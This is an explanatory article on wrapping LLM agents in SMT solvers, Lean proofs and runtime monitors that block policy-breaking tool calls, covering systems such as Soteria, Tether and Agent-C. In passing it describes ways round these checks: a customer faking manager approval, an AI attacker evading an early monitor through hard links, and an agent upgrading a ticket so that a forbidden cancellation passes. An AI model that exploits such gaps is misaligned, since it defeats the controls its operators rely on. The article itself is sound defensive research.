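# SMT solvers, theorem provers and consistency checkers as runtime constraints on learned AI systems

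## What does it mean to put a solver around a learned system?

A learned component is a part of a computer system whose behaviour comes from training, such as a language model that answers customers or a neural network that steers a vehicle. Because no programmer wrote out that behaviour, nobody can read the code to see what the component will do with the next input. One response is to leave the component unchanged and have a second program test each output against a specification, a set of rules in a formal language, before the output takes effect. This test is called a runtime check. The programs that perform it come from automated reasoning, a branch of computer science much older than today's language models.

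In this arrangement, the learned component only proposes actions, and the checker decides whether to allow them. The check depends only on the proposal, so it works the same way whether the component is mistaken or a customer has manipulated it. Checking whether a refund is within policy is also much simpler than holding the conversation that led to it. The arrangement still requires trust in the rules, the translation of the proposal into the terms of the rules, the checker, and the assumption that the component has no other way to act.

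One example will serve throughout. A shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can call software tools, and one of the tools pays out refunds. The agent may refund up to 100 dollars without approval, and only to the original payment method or a gift card. The restriction on where the money goes holds with or without approval. In logical notation, where ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is:

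(amount ≤ 100 ∨ approved) ∧ (method = original ∨ method = gift card)

### Satisfiability, validity and the negated claim

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its unknowns makes it true. For example, "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true, but no values satisfy "p and not p". A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula is satisfiable when every unknown is either true or false. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic, strings and arrays, which fix the meaning of symbols like + and <.

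*Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginners' tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), starts with an age puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns "sat" and a model, which is a set of values that makes both statements true. Here, Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. An exercise then changes the 22 years to 20. The puzzle now has no solution in whole numbers, so the answer is "unsat", but it still has one in real numbers, with Alice at 16⅔ and Bob at 13⅓.

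A solver's answer depends on the theory it uses, and a poor choice of theory can hide a bug. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2011) gives the example of a search program that adds two numbers to find a midpoint. The sum of two positive integers is always positive in ordinary arithmetic, but in signed 32-bit arithmetic 2³⁰ plus 2³⁰ wraps round to a negative number, and the program reads outside its array. A solver that works with ordinary integers would miss this bug, while one that works with fixed-width machine numbers finds it.

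A formula is valid if every choice of values makes it true. A safety rule usually needs to be valid, but a solver looks for only one choice that makes a formula true. According to SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that defines a common input language for SMT solvers, a formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is not satisfiable there. To prove that a rule follows from some facts, one therefore asserts the facts and the negation of the rule, then runs the solver. If the solver returns "unsat", the facts cannot hold while the rule fails. If it returns "sat", it also returns a model, which is a counterexample.

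The negation of the refund rule describes every way of breaking it:

(amount > 100 ∧ ¬approved) ∨ (method ≠ original ∧ method ≠ gift card)

A proposal to send 140 dollars to the original card without approval fits this description, so the solver returns "sat" and the checker blocks the payment. A proposal to put 60 dollars on a gift card does not fit, so the checker allows it. An ordinary if-statement would work just as well here because every value is known. A solver becomes useful when some values are still unknown.

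Suppose the agent proposes to refund an order to the original card, minus a 25-dollar return fee. The order total has not yet arrived from the database, but the shop accepts no orders above 120 dollars. The solver checks whether any possible total could lead to a breach and returns "unsat", because the refund can never exceed 95 dollars. If the fee were 15 dollars, the solver would return "sat" with a counterexample, such as a total of 120 dollars, a refund of 105 dollars and no approval.

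This method fails if the facts contradict one another, because no values satisfy them and the solver returns "unsat" whatever the rule is. Contradictions can get in easily. SMT-LIB notes that its language permits a recursive definition in which a function's value is its own negation, and a single such definition makes the whole set of assertions unsatisfiable. A checker with that definition would pass every refund. To prevent this, the checker should first run the solver on the facts alone and continue only if it returns "sat".

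### How an SMT solver reaches its answer

The solver handles the return-fee case without trying every possible order total. De Moura and Bjørner describe the usual design, in which a SAT solver handles the logical choices and a separate theory solver handles the arithmetic. The theory solver accepts only lists of statements that must all hold at once, so the SAT solver handles any "or" in the formula.

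The solver begins by giving each elementary statement a letter:

- T: total ≤ 120
- F: amount = total − 25
- O: method = original
- G: method = gift card
- A: amount > 100
- P: approved

The facts and the negated rule together become:

T ∧ F ∧ O ∧ ((A ∧ ¬P) ∨ (¬O ∧ ¬G))

The SAT search comes next. It treats the letters as true/false unknowns and ignores the arithmetic behind them. It decides by guessing a value for a letter, propagates by working out which other values the guess forces, and backtracks when a guess leads to a contradiction. In this example, propagation determines nearly all the values. T, F and O must be true. Since O is true, the second bracket fails, so the first must hold, which makes A true and P false. G is free, and the search sets it to false. The formula is therefore satisfiable if the arithmetic is ignored.

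The theory solver then takes the arithmetical statements behind T, F and A and tests whether they can hold together. In whole dollars, "more than 100" means "at least 101", and the statements yield three bounds:

- amount − total ≤ −25
- total ≤ 120
- −amount ≤ −101

Adding them up cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −6, which is impossible. De Moura and Bjørner explain that, for bounds of this kind, the solver can build a graph with one point per variable, one point for zero, and one weighted edge per bound. The bounds contradict each other if the graph contains a loop whose weights sum to less than zero.

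The theory solver now returns the reason for the failure as a new clause, ¬T ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬A, which means that at least one of the three must be false. This clause is a theory lemma, a statement that is true by arithmetic alone. The SAT solver adds it to the formula and searches again. T and F are still true, so A must be false, and the first bracket fails along with the second. The solver has no guesses left to undo, so it returns "unsat". Harder formulas need many rounds, but the process always ends, because finitely many elementary statements allow only finitely many lemmas.

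The lemma is more useful because it mentions only three letters. A lemma that covered the whole assignment, including payment method and approval, would have excluded only that one combination, and the search could have hit the same arithmetic conflict in another. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the *Handbook of Satisfiability*, describes other ways to reduce the search. The solver can call the theory solver while an assignment is still incomplete and drop a hopeless branch early, and the theory solver can deduce values for letters that the search has not reached. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, has this general structure. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* (Bjørner and Nachmanson) describes a set of theory solvers cooperating around a SAT solver that learns clauses from conflicts.

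### Why "unknown" is a possible answer

An SMT solver can also return "unknown", which SMT-LIB defines as an inconclusive search. The causes it lists include resource limits and the incompleteness of the solver. Satisfiability problems can take exponential time in the worst case, so a solver that must answer before a payment goes out may run out of time.

A deeper source of incompleteness is undecidability. A class of formulas is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer for every formula in the class. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that first-order logic in general, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", is undecidable, so no solver can settle every question in it. SMT solvers get their reliability from smaller classes of formulas that are decidable, and it can be surprising which classes qualify. Formulas that only add whole numbers and multiply them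 by constants are decidable. Barrett and colleagues note in their tutorial that the problem becomes undecidable once a formula may multiply two unknown whole numbers. The same formulas over real numbers remain decidable, although deciding them can take a great deal of computation.

The refund rule is in the decidable part because it compares an amount with a constant and a payment method with two names. If the amount were instead a quantity times a unit price, with both unknown, the query would belong to the undecidable class. Many individual queries in that class are still easy, and solvers use heuristics that often succeed on them, but success can't be guaranteed in advance.

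A checker is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the formal rule, and complete if it accepts everything that satisfies the rule. Neither property is worth much alone, since a checker that refuses every refund is sound and one that accepts every refund is complete. When the solver returns "unknown", the designer has to give up one of the two. If the checker refuses the action, it stays sound, but some of its refusals will be false blocks, which stop permissible actions. If it accepts, a breach may get through. Refusing is the natural choice for payments, although it will annoy some customers.

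Rules with "for all" in them cause this problem more often. Barrett and colleagues report that cvc5, another leading solver, by default usually answers such queries quickly with either "unsat" or "unknown" and generally does not try to establish "sat". A checker with these settings can approve an action, but when it refuses one, it will often have no counterexample to show the agent or a human reviewer.

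All of this assumes that the solver's "sat" and "unsat" are themselves correct. Solvers are large programs, and they have bugs.

### Solvers, theorem provers and consistency checkers

An SMT solver takes formulas and a theory, and returns one of its three answers without human help. If the answer is "sat", it can supply a model, and if it is "unsat", it can often supply a core, a subset of the assertions that conflict on their own. Some solvers also write out a proof of "unsat". In the return-fee case, the core would contain both facts about the amount, the choice of payment method and the negated rule, because removing any one of them makes a breach possible.

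A theorem prover takes a statement and a set of axioms, and builds or checks a formal proof of the statement from those axioms. A person or an AI system often supplies the main steps. With this help, provers can handle mathematics well beyond the reach of automatic solvers. If an attempt fails, the statement may be false, or the right proof may not have been found yet. General-purpose provers are also awkward for everyday arithmetic. They need the axioms of arithmetic as part of the input, and the handbook chapter by Barrett and colleagues calls the resulting performance "often unacceptable". Several interactive provers pass routine steps to an SMT solver.

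A consistency checker determines whether a set of statements, or the outputs of several components, can all be true together. An SMT solver can do this too, because a set of formulas is consistent exactly when some model satisfies all of them. Which answer is good depends on the question. When the solver checks whether a refund breaches a rule, "unsat" is the good outcome, because it means that no breach exists. When it checks whether two databases agree, the good outcome is "sat", which is a much weaker result because it shows only that the statements could all be true, not that any of them is.

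### Where a check can stand

The earliest point for a check is during text generation. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and before it picks each one, a checker can remove the tokens that would break a rule. For the refund agent, the field that names the payment method could then contain only "original" or "gift card".

The system can also run the check after the agent has written a complete tool request, and hold the request until the solver returns a result. The refund example has assumed this placement so far. The checker then has the whole proposal, including the amount and the approval status, before any money moves.

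A neural controller in a car may choose an acceleration that breaks no rule at that instant but makes a collision unavoidable two seconds later. A runtime check on a machine that acts continuously therefore has to consider what can happen next as well as the present. A shield is a check of this kind, which replaces any action after which safety could no longer be assured.

A solver can also check the network itself. A trained network is a very large arithmetic formula, so a solver can in principle test whether any input within a given range pushes the output past a given bound. If the shop used a neural network to score refund requests for fraud, this check could show that changing the amount by a few cents would not change the verdict on a particular request.

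Finally, a check can sit between subsystems and compare their outputs. For example, the order database may list a purchase at 80 dollars while the agent's summary of the same case lists it at 180. A consistency checker can detect this mismatch without any rule about refunds, if someone has specified that the two figures must match. It cannot determine which figure is wrong, and it will miss the error if both systems copied the same wrong price.

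## How is an agent's action checked before it is carried out?

To pay out a refund, a language model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. An ordinary program then reads that text and runs the tool. Every tool call goes through this program, so it is the natural place for a check. Adding one can take very little work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) overrode a single method to add a check to an airline simulation that other researchers had built.

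Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, spell out the procedure for a check that uses an SMT solver. For the refund agent, it runs like this:

1. The agent proposes a refund of 140 dollars to the original card, and the checker holds the call.
2. The checker looks up which values it needs. A domain expert has listed, for each tool, the values on which the rules depend. Tools that no rule restricts have an empty list, and their calls skip the check.
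3. The checker collects the values. The amount and the payment method are arguments of the call. Whether a manager approved the refund is part of the state of the case, so that value has to come from somewhere else.
4. The checker turns the values into assertions and adds them to the rules, which stay the same from call to call.
5. The solver runs. Depending on its answer, the program either runs the tool or sends the agent a refusal.

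### A 140-dollar refund in SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB puts each operator in front of its arguments, so "amount ≤ 100" becomes `(<= amount 100)`. Lines that begin with a semicolon are comments. The whole case fits in a few lines:

```
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-datatype Method ((original) (gift-card) (other)))
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(declare-const method Method)

; the proposed call and the state of the case
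(assert (= amount 140))
(assert (not approved))
(assert (= method original))
(check-sat)

; the negated rule
(assert (not (and (or (<= amount 100) approved)
                  (or (= method original)
                      (= method gift-card)))))
(check-sat)
```

The first `check-sat` tests the facts alone, to catch contradictions among them, and returns "sat". The second includes the negated rule and also returns "sat", so the checker blocks the payment. If a manager had approved the refund, the second assertion would be `(assert approved)`, the second `check-sat` would return "unsat", and the checker would allow the payment.

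Winston and colleagues' checker instead asserts that the policy permits the call, so "sat" allows the call and "unsat" blocks it. The two methods give the same verdict when every value is fixed, but they differ when a value is missing. Suppose the line about approval is missing from the file. The negated rule is still satisfiable with `approved` set to false, so the checker above blocks the refund. The rule itself is also satisfiable, with `approved` set to true, so Winston and colleagues' method allows a 140-dollar refund that nobody approved.

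An incomplete rule can also let forbidden calls through. Winston and colleagues tried one encoding that permitted cancellation within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid it afterwards. For an older booking, the solver could set "cancellation allowed" to true, and the checker let forbidden cancellations through. If the checker had asserted "cancellation not allowed" and required "unsat" before allowing the call, the same rule would have blocked the cancellation of every older booking. For actions that are hard to reverse, the negated form is the better default.

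### Where the facts come from

The solver cannot test whether a manager approved the refund, because it works only with the assertions the checker supplies. In the system of Winston and colleagues, a language model, GPT-4o, fills in the values from the conversation and the call, so the check itself includes a learned component. If a customer writes "your manager already agreed to this", that model might record an approval, and the solver would then pass the refund without any fault in its logic.

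A database is a safer source when it has the answer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used gates that read the proposed call and the current database state but cannot change either. But some rules depend on information found only in the conversation, such as whether the customer has supplied a required detail.

Many rules also depend on what happened before the call. Suppose the refund agent pays 70 dollars on an order and then another 70 on the same order. Each payment is under the limit, so a checker that looks at each call separately allows both, and the customer receives 140 dollars. To catch this, the rule has to limit the total refunded on the order, and the checker has to keep a trace, the recorded sequence of actions and results. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that most real policies depend on the events and information behind a request.

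He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as formulas over the trace. One airline rule permits cancellation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. With ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there exists" and ≺ for "happens before", it reads:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

One formula requires an earlier call to have confirmed that no flight on the same reservation has been flown. Another requires a refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the reservation. The checker therefore also records which tool results contributed to each value, so that it can refuse an amount the agent made up.

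### Evaluating a rule and solving for one

Once every value is known, nothing remains to search for. The checker puts the values into the rule and works out the result, as a spreadsheet would:

(140 ≤ 100 ∨ false) ∧ (original = original ∨ original = gift card)
= false ∧ true
= false

Formulas over a trace are no harder to check, because a trace has finitely many entries and "for every" and "there exists" become loops over a list. The runtime monitor of He and colleagues does this without running a solver. It adds the proposed call to the end of the trace as a tentative entry, evaluates the formulas that mention the tool being called, and blocks the call if any of them is false.

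Plain evaluation of this kind already prevents many errors. Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records through tools. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require a refusal and others a correct change, and that success depends on both the final database and what the agent told the customer. In the airline tasks, the booking system does not check the airline's cancellation rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes through if the agent requests it.

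The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* refused 33 calls in 24 runs of these airline tasks. Fourteen were cancellations of ineligible bookings, eight had the wrong compensation amount, and six tried to change basic-economy tickets. The success rate rose by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26), and the share of runs with a wrongful change to the records fell by 0.19. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that gates added little in the retail part, where the tools already reject forbidden requests.

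*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a build step that turns policy documents into guard code, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. The guard code then runs before each action. Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of calls, uses a solver while the model is still writing the call.

A solver is necessary in two situations. One is making a decision that depends on unknown values, such as a refund minus a return fee when the order total has not arrived. The other is analyzing the rules themselves, where every value is unknown because the result must hold for every call an agent might make.

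### Proving the policy first and evaluating it later

The two methods combine well. Before deployment, a solver or theorem prover shows that the policy has some property for all inputs. During operation, a simple program evaluates the same policy on the actual values. The slow and uncertain work is done before any customer is waiting, so an answer of "unknown" takes up some of an engineer's time but does not block a legitimate refund.

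Google released a tool of this kind on 18 August 2026 for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language in which cloud systems express access rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the motive: AI agents now write and rewrite such policies, and an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests while leaving it wrong elsewhere. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* goes through Google's examples. In one of them, a policy should open only ports 80 and 443, and only in production. An agent shortens it:

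```
before: (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
after:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), so the new version opens port 443 everywhere. The verifier, which runs Z3, reports a violation with a counterexample in which `is_prod` is false and the port is 443. If the refund rule lost its brackets in the same way, it would accept a gift-card refund of any amount without approval.

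Engineers can also use "assume" and "assert" blocks to state a property that the policy must have. One example assumes that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds a request for a privileged production workload that meets both assumptions but that the policy allows. This applies the negated-claim method used earlier for a single refund to a whole policy.

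The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if an expression contains a custom function it cannot fully analyze. According to Digital Magazin, Google claims that every violation its own tool reports is real and reproducible. If true, this rules out false alarms but not missed violations. The tool also limits how deeply it searches nested data structures, so anyone relying on a "Verified" result needs to know whether that limit applied.

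Amazon Web Services announced a feature called Policy in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). Policy works with AgentCore Gateway to intercept every tool call and check it against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Users can write the rules in ordinary English, and the service converts them to Cedar. Cedar's designers kept the language small enough that its policies translate into a decidable part of SMT-LIB.

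In December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which adds analysis before deployment. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and tool-call logs. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. The service sends approved policies to the gateway or a sandbox, denies access to tools and network destinations by default, and enforces the rules outside the agent's software.

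AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the company's annual conference that the product's use of mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, ITWeb reports. He also said that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error (nearer 37% if errors are independent). That is a fair reason to want checks that do not fail at random. But the claim about misinterpretation goes too far, because a language model drafts the rules, and if it drafts one badly, the proof will be about the wrong rule.

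A proof can also cover the code that performs the check. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a small function for each rule. One such function compares a refund's destination with the original payment source before the agent may cancel an order. The model then writes a proof in Lean, a programming language and theorem prover, that the function agrees with a formal specification. Lean's proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so an accepted proof can be trusted even though an unreliable model wrote it. However, the same kind of model also wrote the specification, and Lean does not check whether the specification expresses the intended rule.

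### Tether: one policy for the proof and the monitor

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Terminal commands are harder to check than refunds because the text of a command may not show what it does. A command that starts a script, for example, could read any file and contact any server. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. It translates the record into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the changes.

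The policy uses labels that run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Suppose an inventory file is labeled Sensitive and a status report is labeled Public. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. It also allows the agent to copy the inventory into the report, but the report's label then becomes Sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it. Copying the inventory through several temporary files does not avoid the block, because each copy keeps the label.

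The policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that seven properties hold for every sequence of allowed actions, however long. One of them is that Secret data never enters the agent's working memory. The core of the argument is an induction on the working memory's label, T, which starts at Sensitive or below. Only two kinds of action change T, reading a resource and receiving data from the network. Each sets T to the higher of its old value and the source's label. The policy allows these actions only if the source's label is Sensitive or below, so no allowed action can raise T above Sensitive, and T stays at Sensitive or below after any number of them.

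A language model writes the full proofs and Lean checks them. The monitor runs the same Lean definition of the policy that the proofs are about, so there is one less way for the enforced rules to differ from the proved ones. The proofs take the abstract actions as given, though, so testing has to show whether Tether derives the right ones from a real command. An AI attacker told to get around an early version succeeded 40% of the time, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file two names. After two rounds of fixes, its success rate on ten tasks was zero.

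The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of system-administration and software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Seventeen of those false blocks came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a language-model monitor given the same policy as text, caught 89.2% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 3.5% of harmless runs.

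The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the team refined its policy on traces from the benchmarks and so tested it partly on familiar material. The figure also covers only runs that were "in scope". The team counts 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other as beyond any formal monitor, because judging them requires understanding the content. For example, an agent that puts a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about the flow of data.

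### What a refusal does to the task

Winston and colleagues tested their solver check on the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and each task ran four times. The check reduced the share of the agent's changes to the records that were invalid from about half to 29%. Task success rose only slightly but became more consistent. With the check, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts was 26% lower than the chance of succeeding on one, compared with 40% lower without it.

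The remaining 29% could have several causes. A change can follow every rule and still be wrong for the task, and the model that fills in the values can make mistakes. The agent also made fewer correct changes than before, perhaps partly because the check blocked some correct ones and partly because the agent sometimes failed to recover after a refusal.

Checking actions one at a time can leave a task half finished. For example, a customer wants to cancel an order and get a refund. The agent cancels the order first and then proposes the refund, which the checker blocks because it lacks approval. The customer is left with neither the goods nor the money. Each decision was correct, but nobody had tested whether the whole sequence could be completed. The agent may then repeat the same call, try small variations or give up.

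Telling the agent why an action was refused helps somewhat. Winston and colleagues return the core of conflicting assertions and give the agent up to three chances to revise its plan. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint. The fuller refusal raised task success for four of the five models tested. The system can also repair a call without the model, by searching for a similar call that keeps the customer's purpose and proving that the policy allows it. In *MENTOR* (2026), solver constraints block unsafe arguments, while the agent gets advice on how to make progress from templates derived from the procedure manual. All these aids still start from the state the agent has already reached.

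### Checking the plan before the first call

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, requires the agent to write a plan in a small programming language before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph in which each point is a stage of the work and each arrow leads to the next stage, usually through a tool call. An arrow can have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the agent may follow it. For a cancellation, the plan might have the agent look up the booking, compute how long ago the customer made it, and then either cancel or decline, depending on whether 24 hours have passed.

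No tool has run yet, so the plan's values are unknown and evaluation is impossible. Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3. At each stage, the verifier keeps a formula Σ that describes everything the plan can know at that point, and it checks three things:

- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition P. If the call has guard g, then Σ ∧ g must imply P.
- The plan cannot get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and Σ must imply that at least one of its guards is true.
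- Every path through the plan satisfies the policy formulas by the time it ends.

The cancellation plan above passes the first two tests but fails the third, because no path checks whether the customer has already flown. The verifier returns the formula that failed, and the agent revises the plan, up to eight times in the main experiments. With ready-made, verified sub-plans for common procedures, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

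The runtime monitor tests every call against the trace, because the agent may still depart from its plan and some plans never pass in full. If the agent tries to cancel before the flight check, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan, starting with the flight check. The agent then makes that check and tries to cancel again. If the booking is ineligible, the plan has a branch that declines the request. The default mode also allows harmless actions outside the plan, such as looking up another booking, while a strict mode allows only the planned steps.

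He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks, which covered airline service, retail service, and work with files and terminals. Conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, was 100% for Soteria with every model and at most 93% for the alternatives. The alternatives included a second language model that judges each call and two monitors with their own rule formats.

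The team added the components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks to see how much each contributed. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without a violation.

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| With plan verification | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
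| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Plan verification removed only three violations for each model, and the runtime monitor, which needs no solver, removed the rest. This is expected, because a proof about a plan gives little assurance about an agent that does not follow it.

The monitor blocks any call that would break one of the team's 98 formulas, and the score counts breaches of those same formulas, so the 100% result follows almost directly from the design. The same is true of the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, where unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids and guarded agents made none. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones. The 100% figure shows that the monitor enforces its formulas, but not how well those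 formulas capture the airline's policy.

Task success is more informative, because blocking actions is not enough to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88.0% of the airline tasks with Soteria and 56.0% with the best alternative, and on 90.4% and 46.5% of the retail tasks. Without a plan, the model often collected all the information it needed for a retail task and then passed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when, but required more planning work.

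The gain was much smaller in other comparisons. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria and a rival monitor called AgentSpec each completed 60% of the airline tasks, regardless of violations. In five repeated runs with a smaller planning budget, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the file and terminal tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, although most of the unguarded completions involved a violation.

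One airline task, run without the monitor, shows how hard it is to write the formulas well. A customer wanted to cancel two bookings, and the rules allow cancellation of business-class tickets. The agent upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave it full credit. He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their monitor would have stopped this run because the agent skipped the flight check. But their eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so on its own it would accept the cancellation if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

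## Can a solver constrain a language model while it is generating?

The checks described so far run after the agent has finished writing a tool call. In constrained decoding, a check runs during generation, so the agent cannot write a forbidden call.

To generate each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a step called masking before the draw, which gives zero probability to every token that cannot lead to a permitted output and scales up the others so they sum to one.

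Suppose the refund agent has just written `"method": "`. The model gives the token `original` a probability of 0.55, `pay` (the start of `paypal`) 0.35 and `gift` 0.10. The mask removes `pay`, so the agent can no longer name PayPal. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.65, raises `original` to about 0.85 and `gift` to about 0.15.

### From grammars to types

The easiest constraint to enforce is a grammar, a set of rules for building strings. For the refund call it might be:

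```
call   ::= {"tool": "refund", "method": method, "amount": number}
method ::= "original" | "gift card"
```

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next. An ordinary parser would not work here because it judges complete texts and would reject unfinished text. The test should instead be whether the text belongs to the prefix language of the target language L. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the set of strings that some continuation turns into a member of L. If every token keeps the text in the prefix language, and generation may stop only at a member of L, the finished output is always in L.

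Tokens complicate this because they rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. A model might write `gift card` as `gi`, `ft` and ` card`. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles the mismatch by analysing the vocabulary and grammar together in advance, which leaves less work for each generation step.

Grammars catch only a small part of the errors in program code. When Mündler and colleagues had language models write TypeScript, on average 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and 94% were type errors. In one of their examples, the unfinished program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`. The result is grammatical but does not compile.

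To reject that continuation, the checker has to work out whether any continuation could turn `num` into text. Mündler and colleagues search a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations. From "number", `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to "text". Because this path exists, the checker allows `.toString()`. It rejects `, 10)`, which would leave `num` as a number.

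This more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new code or translated existing code. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, since a program can have correct types and still compute the wrong answer.

### Prefixes that lead nowhere

Neither a grammar nor a type system of this kind handles arithmetic between fields. Suppose the shop splits a 95-dollar refund between two gift cards, and neither card may receive more than 50 dollars. If the agent writes 40 for the first card, it has broken no rule, but the second card would then need 55 dollars. The prefix is legal but has no legal completion. A mask that tests only whether the text has broken a rule so far will still let the agent write 40.

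An SMT solver can detect it early by treating the unwritten amount as an unknown. With a and b for the two amounts, the constraints are:

a + b = 95, 0 ≤ a ≤ 50, 0 ≤ b ≤ 50

If the agent has written only the digit 4, then a is either 4 or between 40 and 49. The solver returns "sat", for instance with a = 45 and b = 50, so the digit stays. For the next digit, 5 to 9 give "sat", while 0 to 4 give "unsat", as does ending the number at 4. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) describes NetNomos, a system that works this way. Before each token, a solver computes the valid choices from a set of logical rules and the text so far.

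Deciding whether a partial output can still become a permitted one can be much harder than checking a finished output, and the solver may return "unknown". The designer has more freedom here than with a payment that is about to go out, because the finished output can still be checked. *ChopChop* (2025) separates the test on prefixes from the test on the finished string. If the final test is sound, a prefix test that is too permissive can lead to dead ends but cannot let a forbidden output through. A prefix test that is too strict makes some permitted outputs impossible to generate. It is therefore reasonable to continue after "unknown" during generation and to refuse after "unknown" at the end. *AGDecode* (2026) claims a prefix test that is both sound and complete, even while a word is only partly written.

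The other remedy for a dead end is for the program to delete the last part of the text and let the model try again, up to some limit.

### Agent-C: generate, check, backtrack

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, combine a grammar, a solver and backtracking in a system called Agent-C. Its rules cover the order of calls as well as their contents. One rule requires the agent to have identified the customer as the owner of an order before it looks up the order's details. For each call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

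1. The model writes the name of a tool, under a grammar for tool calls.
2. It writes the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model writes another.
3. Once all the arguments are there, Agent-C queries the state of the tools through read-only functions. For a refund, one such function compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order.
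4. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one formula. The solver, Z3, tests whether it is satisfiable.
5. If the answer is "sat", the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model tries again. When the attempts run out, Agent-C records an error message that the model sees on its next turn.

The method works during generation, but the solver runs once per complete call rather than once per token, which saves a good deal of solver time.

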